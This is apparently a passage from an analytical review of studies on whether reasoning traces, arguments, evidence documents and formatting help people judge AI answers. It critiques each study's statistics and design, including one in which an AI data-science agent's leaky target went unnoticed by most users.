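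Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments, so they could not be a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. The published acceptance rates convert into these rejection rates.

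| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, as the researchers intended. Arguments for and against raised error detection by about seven percentage points and lowered false alarms by about as much. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the improvement in error detection has a standard error of about seven points and could easily be due to chance.

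Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that measure, the group without explanations did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided arguments. People who saw a trace rejected wrong answers 21 percentage points more often than right ones, the same gap as with two-sided arguments. The trace helped them recognise right answers but didn't help them catch errors.

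In one example of a two-sided argument, participants had to judge whether a certain integral equals π²/4 − 2, which it does. The case against this answer mostly listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error in one step that would give π²/4 + 2 instead. A reader who remembers some calculus can use this to see which step to check, even though the answer has no flaw to find.

#### Did it matter what participants knew?

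The researchers assumed that participants had basic scientific knowledge because of their schooling. Before showing each answer, they also asked whether the participant could solve the problem. The table shows how often participants then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Participant's own view | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
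| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Explanations seemed to help people who didn't know the answer and to be useless or harmful to people who did. Those who said they could not solve the problem gained between 4.5 and 12.2 points, which is some evidence against the idea that only knowledgeable readers benefit. But each group's roughly 200 judgments are split three ways here, and the figures combine catching errors with accepting right answers. People also reported whether they could solve the problem, which is different from whether they could judge the steps.

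Participants' answers to another question suggest that they were not good at judging the steps. After each judgment, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that they found the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones. Rejecting every answer with a trace they found unhelpful would therefore be right more often than accepting every answer only if the AI were wrong more than about 44% of the time.

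Participants rated the one-sided arguments highest, finding 83.0% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found 56.5% of the traces helpful for this, even though the traces came from the model that gave the answer.

### A measure of error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues call an explanation verifiable if it lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. To measure this, they sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a judge assesses it correctly without an explanation. They then calculate the share of answers in each group that a judge assesses correctly with the explanation, and average the four shares.

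In the invented example below, a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| Answer | Judgment without the explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 3 (50%) |

The score is (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.70. This reader judges 88 of the 100 answers correctly. Someone who accepts every answer gets 90 right but scores only (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.50. A reader who guesses, or who ignores the explanation and repeats their earlier judgments, also scores 0.50.

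The last row matters most for the claim about domain knowledge because it contains the errors people would miss without the explanation. They would catch the errors in the third row anyway.

#### What raised the score and what didn't

Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as judges. To check this choice, they also recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. The students judged answers to competition problems correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152. The test ensured that all the students had the relevant knowledge, but the researchers did not compare people with more and less of it. The models' judgments agreed only moderately with the students', so results for model judges may not carry over to people.

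More accurate models did not write more verifiable explanations. In one family of models, training raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 56 percentage points, but the verifiability score hardly changed. One stage of that training, which teaches a model to write answers people prefer, made its errors harder to spot. With an explanation, judges caught 60.2% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, down from 71.7% before that stage. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hid signs of mistakes.

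In the same study, rewriting the explanations with numbered steps, formal language or simpler wording did not reliably help when the answers stayed the same. On grade-school mathematics, all three changes lowered the score for every model tested. Making the less confident answers sound uncertain didn't help much either, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong.

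Two methods did work, and both added information from outside the original explanation. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

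Outside information probably matters because when a model's answer relies on a false claim, its explanation will be consistent with that claim, and rewording the explanation can't correct it. Other attempts at a calculation may expose a mistake, but they did not reliably help on factual questions, where someone still has to establish which claims are true. The stronger fact-checking model did the checking that would otherwise require domain knowledge, but anyone with access to that model could also just ask it the original question.

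### When people can read the evidence

Another way to supply outside information is to show readers the documents behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims that a language model had judged true or false. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. Everyone could open two documents on which the verdict was based. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

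One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A document showed that the claim came from a distorted quotation, whose original said a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader doesn't need to know anything about windmills to see that this contradicts the claim.

Participants could give more than one basis for each decision. They cited the evidence for 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation for 51.8% and their own knowledge for only 20.3%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. People who saw an explanation read less of the evidence. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without one.

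The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Participants declined to use 64.3% of the wrong verdicts and 26.6% of the right ones. They distinguished right from wrong verdicts much better than the exam participants did, but the 64.3% figure overstates how many errors they recognised, since asking for more research doesn't mean they thought the verdict was wrong. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

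Warren and colleagues measured how familiar participants were with the claims and found no effect on the results. However, they had replaced claims that seemed too familiar during testing, so participants may not have differed much in familiarity. The finding fits the idea that ordinary reading can replace domain knowledge when the evidence is clear, but it's not a strong test of that idea.

Knowledge may still matter for judging the evidence itself. The researchers hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess a document's reliability anyway, and took statistics as a good sign. Someone who knew the subject could have asked whether the statistics were plausible.

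### Finding the faulty step

Readers can sometimes find the error itself in a worked solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to grade-school math problems and identify any faulty step. One group read ordinary paragraphs. The others saw the same kind of reasoning as highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram linking each quantity to the next.

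| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were wrong, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The second column is more convincing, because a person can't identify the faulty step just by being suspicious. With only one right solution per person, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. It also had no group that saw answers without the working.

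All of the participants had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, and the researchers assumed they could do the arithmetic. One problem asks for the floor area of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide. To catch a solution that converted this width of 60 inches to 6 feet, a reader would need to know that a foot has 12 inches. Nearly every American student knows this, so those who missed such a mistake probably lost track of the calculation. A clearer layout makes checking easier for people who have the necessary knowledge, but it can't replace that knowledge.

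Layout seems to have mattered more here than in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where numbered steps did little. The judges in those tests were language models, which may follow a long paragraph more easily than people do. The errors also differed, since Zhou and colleagues used solutions in which other researchers had deliberately planted a mistake, so there was always a faulty step to find. When a model makes its own mistakes, it may start from a false assumption and reason correctly from there.

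### Visual puzzles and law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares written explanations on two tasks that depend more on reasoning than on subject knowledge. People choose the shape that completes a visual pattern, or answer logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. The participants were university students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers did not measure or vary their knowledge of the tasks.

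In a preliminary study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing a written or heatmap explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were right about a third of the time before and after the explanation.

The main experiments used separate groups of 20 students and an AI that was right on six of ten questions. The researchers measured error recovery, or how often students rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. On the visual puzzles, recovery was 16.2% when students saw written explanations and 37.5% when they saw the probability the AI gave each option. The differences among the four groups with AI support were not significant (p = .055). The groups also saw different puzzles, and the written explanations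 and the probabilities came from different models.

On the law school questions, written explanations did much better.

| What students saw | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

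The paper reports a significant difference in recovery, but it gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. A rough calculation still supports an effect. Each group made 80 judgments of wrong answers, and if these were independent, the 20-point gain from the language model's explanations would be about 2.7 standard errors.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that written explanations can help people without domain knowledge catch errors. The researchers suggest that words suit a verbal task better than a visual one. The explanations may also have helped because a law school question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text.

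The explanations may also have differed between the two tasks. The researchers asked the model for a sentence or two on each of the four options in the law school questions, but asked it to explain only the option it thought best in the visual puzzles. If students saw the comments on all four options, they could compare the case for the AI's answer with the case for the right one. This would resemble the arguments for and against that Palod and colleagues tested.

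### A familiar subject

Judging used-car prices is closer to the kind of task for which researchers expect domain knowledge to help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Participants saw a car's photographs, specifications and asking price, and decided whether it was overpriced. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw written explanations of its advice.

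People rejected 30.1% of the right advice without explanations and 25.4% with them, a statistically significant drop. They rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Decisions became more accurate overall because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. As with the apartments, people had some familiarity with the subject, but the explanations still didn't help them catch errors.

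Mishra and colleagues measured participants' expertise with cars and found that those with more expertise rejected wrong advice more often (p = .025). But they used expertise only as a control variable, so their analysis doesn't show whether explanations helped the more expert participants more than the others. The same data could be used to test this, since the experiment had a comparison group that saw no explanations.

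### Experts who let an AI do the work

People increasingly ask language models to carry out whole projects, which leaves them far more to check than a single answer would. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals who had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using an AI agent that wrote and ran the code. The participants, who were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, reported their own expertise in data science.

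The data did not record who had left, so participants needed a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to make one from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely to leave, then "predict" this from their hours. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more is meaningless, because the model only recovers a rule the agent made up.

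Of the 15 participants who built a working model, 11 had this flaw in their solution, and none of the 11 noticed it. They included four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. The only two people who noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw were experienced data scientists. Expertise may therefore have been necessary to catch the flaw, but it wasn't sufficient.

Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of the result. Ma and colleagues also report that these participants were more likely to produce invalid solutions, though the evidence for this is weaker. The seven participants who understood their solutions best scored 62% for validity and the others scored 51%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

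Participants then looked for flaws in another analysis without using any AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors visible in the text alone. But none of the 20 participants caught a passage that discussed what a negative correlation would mean, although the results showed correlations of practically zero, such as −0.005. To notice this error, they had to compare the text with the numbers.
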